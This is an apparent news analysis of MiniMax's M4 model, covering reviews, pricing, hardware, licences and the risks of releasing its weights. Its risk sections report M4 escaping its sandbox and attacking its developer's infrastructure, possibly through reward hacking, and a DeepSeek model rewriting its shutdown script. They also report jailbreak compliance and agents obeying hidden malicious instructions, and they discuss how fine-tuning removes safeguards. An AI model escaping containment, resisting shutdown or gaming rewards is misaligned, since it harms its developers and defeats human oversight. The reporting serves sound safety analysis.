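ifanr had access to M4 before the launch and chose tasks that it expected to go wrong. Besides the stadium website, its testers asked for several 3D scenes written entirely in code, without any ready-made images or objects. One was a taxi that could skid through the streets of New York, take off vertically and land on a skyscraper. It worked on the first attempt. For another scene, a steam train crossing a valley, M4 also produced convincing sound effects.

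In a more revealing test, M4 built a copy of Apple's macOS desktop that ran in a web browser, with a working notes app, file manager and music player. After the first version, the testers asked M4 to add a web browser and reported that the music stopped when they moved the progress bar. M4 traced the fault to the way the audio components reconnected and fixed it without breaking anything else. ifanr notes that many models break several old features while repairing one.

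M4's human figures were weak, especially their faces, and some of the complex scenes took 40 to 50 minutes. M4 also turned a fictional company's quarterly report into a seven-slide presentation that needed only light editing. ifanr rated M4 the best Chinese model for office work but placed it behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Neon.

ifanr also tested computer use, in which the model operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. The task was to apply a photographer's usual settings to a set of pictures in Adobe's Lightroom Classic. This program gives automated tools almost no information about its buttons and menus, so M4 had to rely on what it could see. It began by editing the photos one at a time. After a few false starts, it switched to a built-in function that edits many at once, and finished in 16 minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had needed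 40 minutes for the same number of photos two weeks earlier, because it edited each one separately.

This shows how a model can save time by choosing a better method, even if it is no faster at each step. It was only one comparison, though, and DeepSeek's model is much cheaper.

Huxiu's reviewer used M4 for two days and was also impressed, but ranked it lower against the best closed models. M4's skiing game was better than Sol's but worse than Claude Opus 5.5's. The reviewer preferred M4's taste in web design to that of DeepSeek's Flash model and Sol, but found it clearly behind Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable. For a podcast's website, Neon designed an animated vinyl record that the podcast adopted. M4's more ornate version had a rising sun.

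ifanr, by contrast, considered M4's front-end code (the part of a program that users see) equal to that of GPT-6.2 and Opus 5.5. The disagreement is not surprising, since both reviewers judged a small number of results by eye. The Artificial Analysis scores support Huxiu's more cautious view. Visual work could still be one of M4's strengths, because MiniMax trained it specifically for 3D modelling, games and video, and the index hardly tests these.

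The public version of M4 also has reduced cybersecurity abilities, so neither the reviews nor the independent tests show what the full model can do in that field.

### What M4 costs

TechNode reports that M4's API costs $0.80 per million new input tokens, $0.05 per million cached input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens. Cached input is text the server has already processed. Output includes the reasoning the model writes before it answers. According to the software directory TrustList, the rates are the same for short and long texts, unlike M3's.

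Agents benefit most from the discount for cached input. One that takes 40 steps and resends 50,000 tokens of history on average each time uses 2 million input tokens, even though the history itself is far shorter. If 90% of this input is cached and the model writes 50,000 tokens, the task costs about 41 cents:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 200,000 | $0.80 | $0.160 |
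| Cached input | 1,800,000 | $0.05 | $0.090 |
| Output | 50,000 | $3.10 | $0.155 |
| Total | 2,050,000 | | $0.405 |

Without caching, the same task would cost $1.76, more than four times as much. Agent software can lose the savings from caching if it keeps changing the beginning of the history, because the server can normally reuse stored results only up to the first change.

M4 is cheap for its price class, which Artificial Analysis defines as models that cost more than $1 per million tokens for a standard mix of input and output. The median prices in that class are $2 for input and $10 for output. At those prices, with a 90% discount on cached input, the example task would cost $1.26, about three times as much as with M4. 中财网 reports that M4's Chinese prices, 5 yuan for input and 20 yuan for output, are 69% below Kimi's.

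ifanr goes too far, however, in placing M4's price in the "Flash" tier, a common name for small, cheap models. In the summer, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, as Willison noted. M4 costs nearly 6 times as much for input and more than 11 times as much for output. MiniMax's own M3.1 Flash is also much cheaper. At the Chinese prices that Yicai gives for M4, the example task costs 2.54 yuan, compared with 0.58 yuan for M3.1 Flash and 1.60 yuan for M3.

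### Why cheap tokens do not always mean cheap tasks

M4 generated 143 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' index, twice the median of 71.1 million for comparable models. Its price per output token is 69% below the median, but because it generates twice as many, its output for the whole index costs only about 38% less than that of a model with the median price and token count.

Input has an even larger effect on the bill. M4 read 13.9 billion tokens during the same tests, 97 for every token it wrote. If 95% of that input was cached, the costs would be roughly:

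New input: 695 million × $0.80 per million ≈ $556
Cached input: 13.2 billion × $0.05 per million ≈ $660
Output: 143 million × $3.10 per million ≈ $443

Output would then make up only about a quarter of the total, despite having by far the highest price per token.

This helps explain why an average task cost only 35% more with M4 than with M3 ($1.74 compared with $1.29), even though M4 used about a third more tokens and its prices for uncached input and output are more than two and a half times as high. M3 costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Its 80% discount for cached input brings that price to $0.06 per million, slightly more than M4's $0.05, so M4 is cheaper for the largest part of an agent's input.

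The $1.74 is an average over long, difficult tasks, so it does not contradict the 41 cents in the example. It is also the cost at M4's highest reasoning setting. Users can choose a lower one, as ifanr did for one of the two copies of M4 that built the stadium. A lower setting would normally save tokens, but M4 might then score below 47.

Failed attempts cost money too. If a user simply repeats a task until it succeeds, and every attempt has the same chance, the average cost is:

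cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

The next table applies this to Terminal-Bench 4.1, using each model's average cost for the whole index because there are no separate figures for this test.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | $1.29 | 2% | $64.50 |
| M4 | $1.74 | 56% | $3.11 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3.68 | 68% | $5.41 |

M3 costs the least per attempt but would be by far the most expensive way to get this work done. Retrying would not help with many of its failures, because some tasks are beyond its abilities.

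M4 remains cheaper than Kimi in this calculation, but only while checking the results costs little. Suppose a person has to inspect every attempt, at a cost of c dollars. The two models then cost the same when:

(1.74 + c) ÷ 0.56 = (3.68 + c) ÷ 0.68

For command-line tasks, the break-even checking cost is c ≈ $7.30, or about nine minutes of work for someone paid $50 an hour. If checking costs more than that, Kimi is cheaper because it produces fewer failures to inspect. For changes to existing software, M4 is cheaper whatever checking costs, because it also succeeds more often. The same reasoning explains why companies pay much higher prices for the best closed models when mistakes are expensive to find.

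M4's other disadvantage is that it takes an average of 16.9 minutes to finish an index task, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for similar models. Huxiu's reviewer found that even a web page took at least ten minutes. M4 writes 146 tokens a second and M3 only 108, yet M3 finishes an average task in 14.2 minutes. M4's higher speed almost exactly makes up for its longer output, so the extra time probably comes from reading more input, taking more steps or waiting for tools. This hardly matters for work that runs overnight, but a programmer who waits for each result may prefer a faster model, even at a higher price.

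## Who could download and run the weights?

Once MiniMax publishes M4's weights, anyone with enough disk space can download them. Running the full model will probably take at least six of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eleven of Huawei's 950DT chips, and serving many users quickly will take several times as many. Most people will therefore rent M4 from a host or run a smaller model. The licence will determine which companies may host M4 or build products on it.

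### What MiniMax has published

By 6 December MiniMax had published M4's technical report, but not the weights or a licence. The code for MFlashKV, which keeps M4's cache on SSDs, followed on 7 December. *MiniMax M4 출시* notes that MiniMax has not set a date for releasing the weights.

MiniMax and Moonshot have both offered recent models as a paid service before releasing the weights:

| Model | Service launched (2026) | Weights published | Gap |
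|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18 March | 11 April | 24 days |
| MiniMax M3 | 1 June | 12 June | 11 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 19 October | 23 October | 4 days |

The April date comes from NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026), and the date of M3's weights comes from Modular's *Day Zero* (2026). A gap of 11 days would put the release of M4's weights on 14 December, and a gap of 24 days would put it on 27 December. These dates are rough, because MiniMax wants to finish safety evaluations first. Moonshot had also committed to a deadline for K3.

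M4's public repository does not show that its weights will be released soon. MiniMax created M3's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 2 June, according to SemiAnalysis, ten days before releasing that model's weights.

### How MiniMax's licences have changed

*Open-Weights Coding Leader* notes that MiniMax released M2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as copies keep the copyright notice.

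MiniMax wrote its own licence for M2.5. The *MiniMax Model License M2.5* (2026) still allowed free commercial use, but banned military uses and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, among other things. If users broke the terms, MiniMax could end their licence, and they would then have to delete the model. MiniMax would have to enforce this through arbitration in Singapore.

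M2.7's terms were much stricter. The *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* bans all commercial use without the company's prior written authorisation. Individuals, non-profit organisations and academic researchers can use M2.7 for free for non-commercial purposes.

The line between personal and commercial use is not always clear. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *license*, a user asked whether writing a commercial application with M2.7 required permission. The licence allows people to run the model themselves for coding and "development of applications" as personal use, but it defines commercial use as any use intended mainly for commercial advantage or payment, which could cover the same work.

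NVIDIA describes M2.7 as ready for commercial use under a "Modified MIT License". MiniMax may have changed the terms after NVIDIA wrote its page, or NVIDIA may have misread them, since the licence describes its non-commercial terms as "MIT-style".

MiniMax relaxed the rules again with M3. M3's licence lets companies use the model in their products if they display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send MiniMax a one-time notice. They need written authorisation only if the products that use M3 earn more than $20 million a year, regardless of the company's total revenue. The licence still bans military use.

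The licence's opening grants rights only "for non-commercial purposes", but its conditions then explain how to use the model commercially. Those conditions would make little sense if small companies could not use M3 commercially. Still, NVIDIA (2026) labelled its own version of M3 as ready for non-commercial use only.

### How Kimi K3's terms differ

The Kimi K3 License restricts hosting more than M3's licence does, but is more generous to companies that don't host the model. A business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million in any 12 months, including revenue unrelated to K3. The licence exempts internal use, and products that only use the model for particular features do not count as hosting. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display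 the name "Kimi K3".

Kimi K2 did have a modified MIT licence, which may be why Lv described K3's that way. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K2's licence added only the rule about displaying the name, and that the agreement for hosts is new.

Both M3's and K3's licences have a $20 million threshold, but it affects different companies:

| Company | Under M3's terms | Under Kimi K3's terms |
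|---|---|---|
| A large bank uses the model only for internal work | Unclear, since the licence has no exemption for internal use | No agreement needed |
| A coding app that earns $50 million a year runs its own copy | Written authorisation | No agreement needed |
| A cloud company with $1 billion in revenue earns $5 million from hosting the model | One-time notice and attribution | Separate agreement |

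M4's licence could resemble M3's or K3's. M3's terms would make it easier for cloud companies to start hosting M4 on a small scale, while K3's would suit large companies that want to run it for their own use.

A required agreement also creates a legal risk for American hosts. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds Moonshot's threshold, so it must sign a contract with a Chinese company. The US government could restrict such contracts through its rules on transactions with "foreign adversary" entities, or by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list. It is less clear whether courts would let the government block someone who only downloads the weights. Peter Harrell, an export-control expert and former Biden administration official, suggests that a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. The same risk would apply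 to M4 if its licence requires American companies to get MiniMax's authorisation.

### How many chips the weights fill

At exactly 4 bits per parameter, M4's weights would take up 1.37 TB, but the real download will probably be larger. K3's is 1.56 TB, about 12% more than 4 bits per parameter would give. SemiAnalysis lists the settings that explain the difference. Moonshot stores the selectable experts at 4 bits in groups of 32 parameters. In this format, each group also has an 8-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.25 bits. The attention parts, the shared experts and some smaller components stay at higher precision. If that is 16 bits, or 2 bytes, K3 needs:

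Selectable experts: 2.72 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.45 TB
Everything else: 55 billion × 2 ≈ 0.11 TB

The total matches the actual download. The same format would give these figures for M4:

Selectable experts: 2.70 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.44 TB
Everything else: 38 billion × 2 ≈ 0.08 TB

In a 4-bit format, the weights would take up about 1.51 TB, which would fit on a 2 TB drive and take a little under three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. MiniMax has not announced the format, but a 4-bit release seems likely because the company already used 4-bit numbers in M4's reinforcement learning.

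The next table shows how many chips it takes just to hold the weights:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Exactly 4 bits | 4 bits in K3's format | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 288 GB | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Huawei 950DT | 144 GB | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 18 | 19 | 35 |

H100 and H200 chips usually come in servers of eight, so in K3's format M4 would need two H200 servers or three H100 servers.

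### Room for users, and enough speed

The operator also needs memory for the KV cache. M4's technical report settles two points that the launch announcement left open, as *MiniMax M4 출시* explains. M4 stores one list of 256 numbers per token in each layer and uses it as both key and value. Its index stores one key of 128 numbers for every four tokens. With one byte per number in the cache and an assumed two bytes in the index, each token needs:

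Cache: 68 × 256 × 1 ≈ 17.4 KB
Index: 68 × 128 × 2 ÷ 4 ≈ 4.4 KB

A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 2.2 GB, and one of a million tokens about 22 GB. Eight GB300 chips have 2,304 GB of memory. After the weights and a 10% reserve for working memory, about 560 GB remain, enough for about 250 conversations of 100,000 tokens if the chips split the cache without duplicating it. With MFlashKV, the operator could serve more conversations.

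Speed is a bigger obstacle for a busy service. If 250 conversations each need a new token and the experts for each are random, together they use about 93% of the experts in every layer. The chips must then read nearly all the weights for each round of tokens. A GB300 reads about 8 TB a second, so eight of them take about 24 milliseconds to read 1.51 TB. At one token per round, no user would get more than about 42 tokens a second.

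At 100 tokens a second, each round can last only 10 milliseconds. One GB300 reads 80 GB in that time, so the service would need about 19 GB300s or 38 of the 950DTs, not counting time for the cache and computation. This is one reason Moonshot recommends systems of 64 or more chips for K3, far more than the weights alone require. A single user would not face this limit, because one token needs only M4's 66 billion active parameters.

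### What it would cost

Prices for such systems depend on the contract, but an estimate can start from the price of memory. At MiniMax's figure of $220 per gigabyte for high-bandwidth memory, the memory in one GB300 costs about $63,000. It is therefore reasonable to assume about $100,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network. Spread over four years, that comes to just under $3 an hour. Electricity, staff and the owner's profit might bring the rental price to $5 an hour.

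| GB300 chips | What they could do | Purchase | Rental per hour | Rental per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Hold the weights and serve a few users | $0.6 million | $30 | $263,000 |
| 8 | Serve about 250 long conversations, fairly slowly | $0.8 million | $40 | $350,000 |
| 20 | Reach about 100 tokens a second under heavy use, at best | $2 million | $100 | $876,000 |
| 64 | Match the smallest system Moonshot recommends for K3 | $6.4 million | $320 | $2.8 million |

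These are estimates, not quotes, and they rise or fall in proportion to the price per chip.

Running M4 privately saves money only with heavy, steady use. Eight rented chips would cost $960 a day. The 40-step agent task described earlier costs about 41 cents through MiniMax's API, so a company would have to run roughly 2,400 such tasks a day to break even. Eight chips could probably handle this, since the tasks would produce about 1,400 output tokens a second and MiniMax reports more than that from a single 950DT in its own installation. But few companies have that much work for one model around the clock.

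### Who would run the full model

Cloud providers have the strongest reason to run M4, because they can spread the cost over many customers. Large companies and governments may also pay to run a private copy to keep sensitive data on their own machines. Interconnected notes that some users are especially reluctant to send data to systems controlled by a Chinese company.

Many university laboratories could afford to run M4 for short periods, since eight chips would cost about $6,700 a week at the assumed rental price. Retraining all the parameters would take much more hardware. A common method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 44 TB for M4, which would fill the memory of more than 150 GB300 chips. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need less memory.

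Smaller users will mostly depend on hosts, which can appear quickly. Willison reports that seven providers already offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, on the day Moonshot published the weights. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The agreements with Moonshot may partly explain the matching prices, since Interconnected expects them to give the company a share of the revenue. These are first-day prices, so they do not show whether competition lowered them later.

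Moonshot also needed the extra capacity, since high demand after K3's launch forced it to pause new sign-ups. MiniMax is short of computing power too, so it has a similar reason to let others host M4.

M4 may be less profitable to host than K3. MiniMax charges $3.10 per million output tokens, about a fifth of Moonshot's price for K3, but M4 needs a little under two-thirds as much computation per token, excluding attention. A host that matched both developers' prices would earn about a third as much from M4's output for the same computation. M4's smaller cache could make up some of the difference, but only if the host's software supports the new attention design.

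Software was not a serious obstacle for earlier models. Modular, an American AI company, hosted M3 on the day its weights came out. TechNode reported that M3.1 Flash came with instructions for the serving programs SGLang and vLLM and supported several kinds of chips.

### Smaller models and compressed versions

Organisations that cannot afford the hardware for M4 can already run MiniMax's smaller models themselves. NVIDIA tested M2.7 on four H100 chips. Dell's model catalogue lists M3 for a single server with H200 chips, and M3.1 Flash is the same size as M3.

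Others will probably compress M4 after its release. NVIDIA published a compressed version of M3 eleven days after the original weights. Rounding M4's weights to about 2 bits each would probably reduce the model's quality. It would also shrink the model to roughly 0.7 TB, which is still too large for one server with eight H100s.

Developers could also distil M4 into a much smaller model that runs on ordinary hardware but lacks some of M4's abilities. M3's licence applies its commercial terms to "derivative works" but has no clause on whether a model trained only on M3's answers counts as one. If M4's licence has the same gap, companies that sell distilled models will not know whether they need MiniMax's permission.

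## What are the risks of releasing the weights, and what checks come first?

Once MiniMax publishes M4's weights, it cannot take them back, see what people do with them or stop anyone from training away the safeguards. The company has promised internal and outside safety evaluations before the release. It does not appear to have said who the outside evaluators are, what they will test or what result would stop the release. The clearest known danger is hacking, because in MiniMax's own tests M4 found serious, previously unknown software flaws and broke out of its sandbox.

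### What MiniMax has promised

TechNode reports that MiniMax plans to publish the weights after both sets of evaluations, which the company hopes to finish within weeks of the launch. Until then, MiniMax offers only a restricted version of the model through its own services.

MiniMax said it had limited some capabilities in the public model and would provide them separately to a few "compliant domestic research institutions", according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The software directory TrustList, which summarises MiniMax's launch page, lists the separate version as the Cyber edition and describes its recipients as approved security research institutions. If "domestic" is accurate, even qualified foreign researchers will not get it.

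MiniMax may also be delaying the weights over concerns that the model could help break encryption. AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026) relays this from a South China Morning Post report. It gives no new release date, so the concerns may explain the wait MiniMax had already announced rather than a further delay.

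MiniMax does not appear to have said which version's weights it will publish. It would make little sense to reserve the Cyber edition for approved institutions and then give everyone the same abilities, so the restricted version seems more likely. How much that would help depends on how MiniMax restricted it:

- If a filter on MiniMax's servers blocks dangerous requests, the filter does not come with the weights.
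- If MiniMax trained the model to refuse such requests, the ability is still there, and further training could bring it out again.
- MiniMax may have left some hacking skills out when it merged M4's 28 specialists into one model. The weights would then contain less of the ability, although a strong programming model would keep some of it.

### What M4 did in MiniMax's tests

According to Ma, MiniMax reported that M4 showed three abilities during benchmark tests and reinforcement learning. It broke peer-reviewed encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken. It found and patched many previously unknown, high-severity flaws in production-quality open-source software. It also combined several flaws to escape its sandbox, gain extra privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company then strengthened its defences.

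The attack on MiniMax's infrastructure is the most worrying of these, and MiniMax's account doesn't establish its cause. M4 may have been doing a hacking exercise that spread beyond its intended targets. Or it may have attacked the company's systems to score better on some other task, which would be a serious case of reward hacking. If so, M4 could also cause damage when used by people with no bad intentions, many of whom would run it in weaker sandboxes than MiniMax's.

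The code-breaking is better documented. On 20 November MiniMax described attacks by an unreleased model, called MiniMax's Internal Model (MIM), on cryptographic schemes from past competitions held by NIST, the US standards agency. Most of the schemes came from a set of 135 that cryptographers had reviewed in public without finding a practical attack. The times in the table are for running each finished attack and exclude the time spent finding it.

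| Scheme | Purpose | What MIM's attack does | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall-256 | Hash function | Finds collisions | 0.045 seconds |
| Blender-256 | Hash function | Finds collisions | 0.36–2.3 seconds |
| LOCKER | Encryption meant to resist quantum computers | Recovers the shared secret | 2 seconds |
| ROLLO-I-128 | Encryption meant to resist quantum computers | Recovers an equivalent secret key | About 6 seconds |
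| DRS | Digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers | Forges signatures | 0.1–0.8 seconds |

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and a collision is two different files with the same fingerprint. Someone who can produce collisions may be able to swap one file for another without detection. The DRS attack exploited a typing error in the official code that earlier reviewers had missed, while the LOCKER attack required substantial mathematics. MIM shrank the central table of numbers from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes, a factor of about 700 million.

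None of this endangers the public directly. NIST did not adopt these schemes, and CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that MiniMax distinguishes them from AES, RSA and SHA-256, which are in everyday use. The results matter as evidence of the model's ability, and they are easy to check because MiniMax has published the attack programs, each of which either recovers the secret or fails. But nobody outside MiniMax can test the model, so it is unclear how much the company's researchers helped it.

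MIM is probably a version of M4. AIAIAI.FYI, again citing the South China Morning Post, reports that MiniMax's head of AI safety attributed the breaks of NIST candidates to an M4 model. However, MiniMax's November post does not identify MIM as M4, and CoinLab treats them as separate models.

### What changes when the weights are public

MiniMax can block dangerous requests to its API and search its logs for signs of an attack, but it can do neither when someone runs a copy of the model on their own machine. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but MiniMax would have to find the offenders to enforce it.

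Anyone who has the weights can also change the safeguards inside the model. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its parameters, and others can adjust them again. This usually takes a tiny fraction of the data and computing power used in the original training.

A recent test of a DeepSeek model suggests how much a model's behaviour can depend on safeguards outside its weights. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, measured how often the model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The guardrails therefore prevented about 70% of the attempts, but people who download the weights do not get those guardrails. The model was probably V4-Pro-0813, since DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's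 evaluation of that version, published on 25 November, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026).

An API does not give a developer full control either. Anthropic says Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around its ban and access Claude. M4 needs too much hardware for most individuals to run it privately, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could do so, and smaller groups could look for a hosting company with lax rules.

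### Safeguards meant to survive release

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that further training cannot easily remove, with mixed success. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) repeatedly simulated an attacker retraining the model, then adjusted the parameters to make the attack less effective. They reported that the safeguards held through hundreds of steps of hostile training. Qi and colleagues (2024) retested this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that small changes in how they ran the attack could defeat both.

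Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the pre-training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining, outperforming models with safeguards added after pre-training by more than a factor of ten. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

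The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in their context, for example by a search tool. That is a large gap for an agent like M4, which can search the web and take in a million tokens at once.

Filtering training data also works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can remove most texts about dangerous viruses without harming a model's programming ability, but a model that can repair a security flaw must be able to recognise one. If MiniMax did not filter M4's data before pre-training, it is too late to do so now without repeating months of work.

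MiniMax's evaluators can still measure how dangerous the weights would be if malicious users had them. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, as Wallace and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. It remained weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI took these results as a reason to release the models.

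The same test would be especially useful for M4, because it would show whether further training could remove the public version's restrictions. If evaluators could restore the Cyber edition's abilities with a modest amount of training, publishing the restricted weights would be nearly the same as publishing the full ones.

### Evidence from attacks and government tests

Attackers already use open models. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly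 all of them.

Open models contribute to real attacks, but so does access to models whose weights are private. If attackers do well enough with cheap models, they may have little use for M4, which needs at least six of Nvidia's best chips. M4 would matter more for attacks that cheap models cannot manage, such as those that require finding a new flaw. Good security practice is less likely to stop those attacks.

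Kimi K3 is the closest precedent. Forkast's *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (2026) reports that British and American evaluators jointly tested it in July and found that it was the strongest open-weight model for cyber operations and had no safeguards against offensive use. Forkast credits the article to one of its "minds", apparently an AI writer, so the article is a weak source for the governments' findings. Moonshot published the weights four days after the article.

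In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common technique for getting around refusals. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. DeepSeek has released several models since then, and the result is not direct evidence about MiniMax's. But it suggests that hostile users would hardly need to retrain some Chinese models to misuse them.

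### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

DeepSeek published its own rules for releasing weights on 3 December, the day M4 came out. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes them as a risk-management framework that restricts some future open releases. They are much more specific than anything MiniMax has published. DeepSeek approves online service and open weights separately, so it may approve a model for its API but not for download.

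The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek tests every model it intends to open in all four areas without its servers' guardrails, because those will not be there after release. In each area it then assigns the model to one of three levels:

| Level | Ability in that risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
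|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same approval, plus a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's red line |

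If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

On general ability, M4 would be an L2 model, since it only matches the best open-weight model. But DeepSeek sets the level separately for each kind of risk, and M4's level could be higher for cyberattacks than for other risks. MiniMax has not published the comparisons needed to determine this.

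DeepSeek's levels also change as other companies release models. If MiniMax publishes M4, a DeepSeek model that is slightly weaker in every risk area drops from L2 to L1. This makes sense because an attacker could use M4 instead. But if every company follows the same rule, one careless release loosens the standard for all of them. The threshold for L3, the top level, can move too. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model from November to January for safety reasons. If the closed developers slow down while DeepSeek does not, more of DeepSeek's models will reach L3.

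The policy depends on DeepSeek enforcing it on itself. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

### Should MiniMax publish the weights?

DeepSeek argues that open weights let outsiders examine how a model behaves. This would be valuable for M4, because researchers could study its experts and check whether its restrictions hold. Much of this is possible without a public release. Governments tested K3 before its weights were out, and MiniMax could give selected laboratories access to M4's weights. However, MiniMax would then choose its own examiners, and it has not yet named them.

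M4 could also help defenders. It has already patched serious flaws in open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers who could not pay for a security team. Castro (2026) similarly argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on code-breaking research would leave consumers, businesses and the US government more exposed, because weaknesses stay in place until someone finds and reports them. But he is writing about research rather than the release of weights, and he relies on responsible disclosure, in which researchers warn those affected before they publish. An open release gives attackers the same tool on the same day. Defenders then have to find and install every fix, because a single open flaw is enough for an attacker.

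The Cyber edition would give a head start only to defenders in China. A programme that included maintainers of widely used software in other countries would do more to reduce the danger before MiniMax releases the weights.

Privacy is a more practical reason to want the weights. In November the American cybersecurity firm Dragos identified MiniMax as the company whose cloud systems had exposed users' confidential data, including data from some who had opted out of data storage. Unidentified parties had accessed the data, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which cites Reuters. A hospital or bank that ran M4 on its own machines would avoid this risk. Few could afford to, but public weights would let them choose a host they trusted, and competition between hosts might lower prices.

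The risk of releasing M4's weights should be judged by the harm they would add to what people could do anyway. The best argument against worrying is that Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as capable overall, and its weights seem to be public already. But a tie on a general index does not show that the two models are equally good at hacking. M4 did better than Kimi at changing existing software and worse at command-line work, and both skills are useful to an attacker. MiniMax restricted M4, which suggests that its staff think the added harm could be significant.

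The strongest argument for waiting is that MiniMax cannot undo the release if M4 turns out to be dangerous, whereas users lose only a month if it waits that long and the evaluators find nothing. This justifies a short delay with a clear purpose, but not an indefinite one, because the weights lose much of their value as newer models appear and users cannot plan without a release date. MiniMax could make the delay far more useful by naming the evaluators and publishing, before the results are in, which findings would lead it to withhold the weights.

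### What Beijing and Washington may do

The Chinese government could also stop the release. On 8 July, the day of the first reports about MiniMax's model, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) described how Beijing was weighing the security risks of open-weight models against their value to its technology strategy. Analysts told Shen that new rules might be close.

So far the outcome has been milder than the limits on foreign use that The Next Web reported in July. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies were cleared in October. Stan's source, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said AI companies could continue to sell their products "as usual". The announcement came almost six weeks before M4, so it is unclear whether it covers M4's weights.

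Ma reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also announced restrictions meant to prevent misuse. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told her that this was "not an abandonment of open sourcing" but a higher threshold for the most advanced models. Global Times is state-run, so its approval of such limits may reflect official thinking. Restricting the Cyber edition to domestic institutions would fit a policy of keeping the most sensitive abilities in China, though MiniMax may have chosen to do so without any instruction.

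The American government cannot prevent a Chinese company from publishing weights, but it can make them harder to use, for example by restricting contracts between American hosts and MiniMax, as it could with Moonshot. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration chose instead to compete by encouraging American developers to release their own open-weight models. It also called for evaluations of Chinese models, including for signs of censorship.

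Chinese releases of open-weight models also complicate the American debate about slowing AI development. Ma reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 6 December that the American industry should pause development only as part of a global move that included China. China and the United States have agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks. John Quelch, the American president of Duke Kunshan University, a joint Chinese and American institution, suggested to Global Times that the two countries could cooperate on testing models and warning each other of serious incidents. MiniMax's model would be an obvious place to start, because it has attacked its own developer's systems and anyone may soon be able to download it.
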